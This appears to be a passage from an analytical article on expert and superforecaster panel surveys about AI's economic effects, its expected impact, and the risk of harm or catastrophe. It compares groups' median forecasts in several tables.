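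Some people probably ignored the wording and gave a probability anyway, as one superforecaster admitted doing. As titotal points out, this makes the answers hard to interpret even now that the institute has corrected its description of them. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

The institute chose the odd wording so that it could reward accurate forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger, who helps to run the panel, also argued that the mistake hardly affected the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted this but thought the institute should have asked for the probability as well.

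Bouchard's first complaint was that the scenarios included no option for near-stagnation. Even in the slow scenario, AI did half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loaded dishwashers. This could have pushed answers upwards. A member of the research team replied that some panel members had the opposite complaint and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

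### How fast AI improves and what it does

Experts may disagree about AI's future because they expect it to have different abilities, or because they expect the same abilities to have different consequences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists and 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. They estimated the probability of each of the three scenarios, then forecast economic growth both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

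Another economist, Cunningham, had argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ over whether very capable AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues found the reverse. These are the sources of variation in all the experts' forecasts of American growth in 2045–2049, with the slow and moderate scenarios combined into one:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Each expert's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 69.1% |
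| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 26.3% |
| Each expert's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.2% |
| Disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is | 0.3% |

Almost 99% of the disagreement was about growth within a scenario. This is because the median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. An economist who became 10 percentage points more confident of rapid progress would therefore raise their growth forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points.

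This doesn't quite show that the pace of AI is unimportant, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and the growth forecasts are for 15 to 20 years later. If one expert expects AI to take off in 2035 and another expects it to stall, they disagree about pace, but the calculation counts this as a disagreement about effects. Also, about three quarters of the disagreement within scenarios came from the combined slow and moderate scenario, so most of it wasn't about the effects of rapid progress.

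LEAP members answered a shortened version of the survey in February 2026. These are their median answers, with the middle half of the growth forecasts for the rapid scenario:

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth, 2045–2049 | Growth if rapid | Middle half if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.1–5.6% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.8–10.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 23% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.7–11.1% |
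| Superforecasters | 15% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 2.5–5.1% |
| Public | 20% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.5–7.8% |

The three groups of experts gave the same overall growth forecast, and economists thought rapid progress slightly more likely than computer scientists did. The professions differed over how much very capable AI would change the economy, with economists expecting a smaller effect, but views varied more within each profession than between them. At least a quarter of the industry and policy group forecast less growth in the rapid scenario than the median economist did.

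### Nine months of events

In its first wave, in summer 2025, the panel judged how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel answered again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average expected level among people who answered both times:

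| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, without an organised debate between them. In the 2022 tournament, four months of argument moved the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk slightly away from the experts'. This time the superforecasters moved towards the experts, and the gap would have closed completely if the experts had stayed where they were.

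The narrowing of the gap is less certain than the rise. About a quarter of the 264 experts and superforecasters moved by more than a full level, 15% up and 11% down, so individual answers were quite unstable. If the changes follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a rise as large as either group's would rarely occur by chance, but a difference of 0.19 between the two rises fairly easily could. Panel members can also see how others answered when the institute publishes its results, so some superforecasters may have moved because the experts' forecasts were higher, rather than because of developments in AI.

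Other answers suggest that the old difference has nearly gone. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected advanced AI 14 years earlier than the superforecasters did. In spring 2026, the median expert who assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive this century expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The definitions have changed since 2022, so the dates aren't comparable, but the superforecasters now give the earlier ones.

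These forecasts concern how much AI will matter and when, but even a technology of the millennium could be good or bad. A positive effect on the United States over 20 years was predicted by 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. Pew found a similar share among experts in 2024 (56%) but a much lower one among the public (17%). The panel's public consists largely of people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, and even after weighting by age, income and party, they don't seem to think like other Americans.

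### Forecasts of harm and catastrophe

In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. They most often expected it to involve cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

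The more hopeful of the three groups therefore gave higher chances of serious harm. If liking technology made people play down its dangers, the order should have been reversed. Three group averages can't show how individuals think, but one likely explanation is that people who expect AI to be everywhere expect both more benefits and more accidents from it.

A catastrophe was a far larger event, one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians for one caused by AI, and the post on the ninth wave gives their medians for slow and rapid progress up to 2030:

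| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold, but from a very small baseline.

A fivefold difference is small compared with the disagreements between individual experts. If two experts both accepted the median forecasts in the table, but one was certain that progress would be slow and the other that it would be rapid, their estimates for 2100 would be 2% and 10%. To differ a hundredfold, as is common in this debate, they would also have to disagree about how dangerous AI is at a given level of ability, or about how it will develop after 2030. Karger and colleagues' results for economic growth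 suggest the same.

In their written explanations, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first, much as the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had expected.

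Some of the disagreement was about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, or 15% if AI progress is rapid, and in the rapid case the median expert attributed two thirds of the risk to AI. Those who attributed more argued that AI is becoming part of every way a catastrophe could happen, so one without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded war and disease as large dangers even without AI. Two people could expect the same number of deaths from an engineered virus and still give different estimates of AI risk if they disagreed about whether to attribute those deaths to AI.

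### Comparing the figures with earlier ones

The 2022 tournament used nearly the same definition of catastrophe, and its AI experts put the chance of one by 2100 at 12%, more than twice the panel's 5%. The tournament's figure came from about 30 specialists in AI risk and related subjects, whereas the panel includes many economists and computer scientists who don't study catastrophes, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The institute's posts on the ninth wave give neither the superforecasters' catastrophe medians nor a breakdown by profession, so they don't show whether the old gap in risk estimates has narrowed along with the gap in expected impact.

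The 5% also matches the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but that question covered only extinction or permanent disempowerment, so it excluded a disaster that killed a billion people and left the survivors in control.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses "catastrophic" to cover events much smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, which would be over 800 million people. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if things went on as usual. Slattery (2026) explains in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* that a catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. This section's panel answered a more comparable question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, and the median expert's answers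 imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The 272 experts still look more worried, since they gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks separately, but the two panels are much closer than 10% and 0.3% suggest.

The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026 the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. Individual forecasts differed fivefold, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, even though the models presumably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk.
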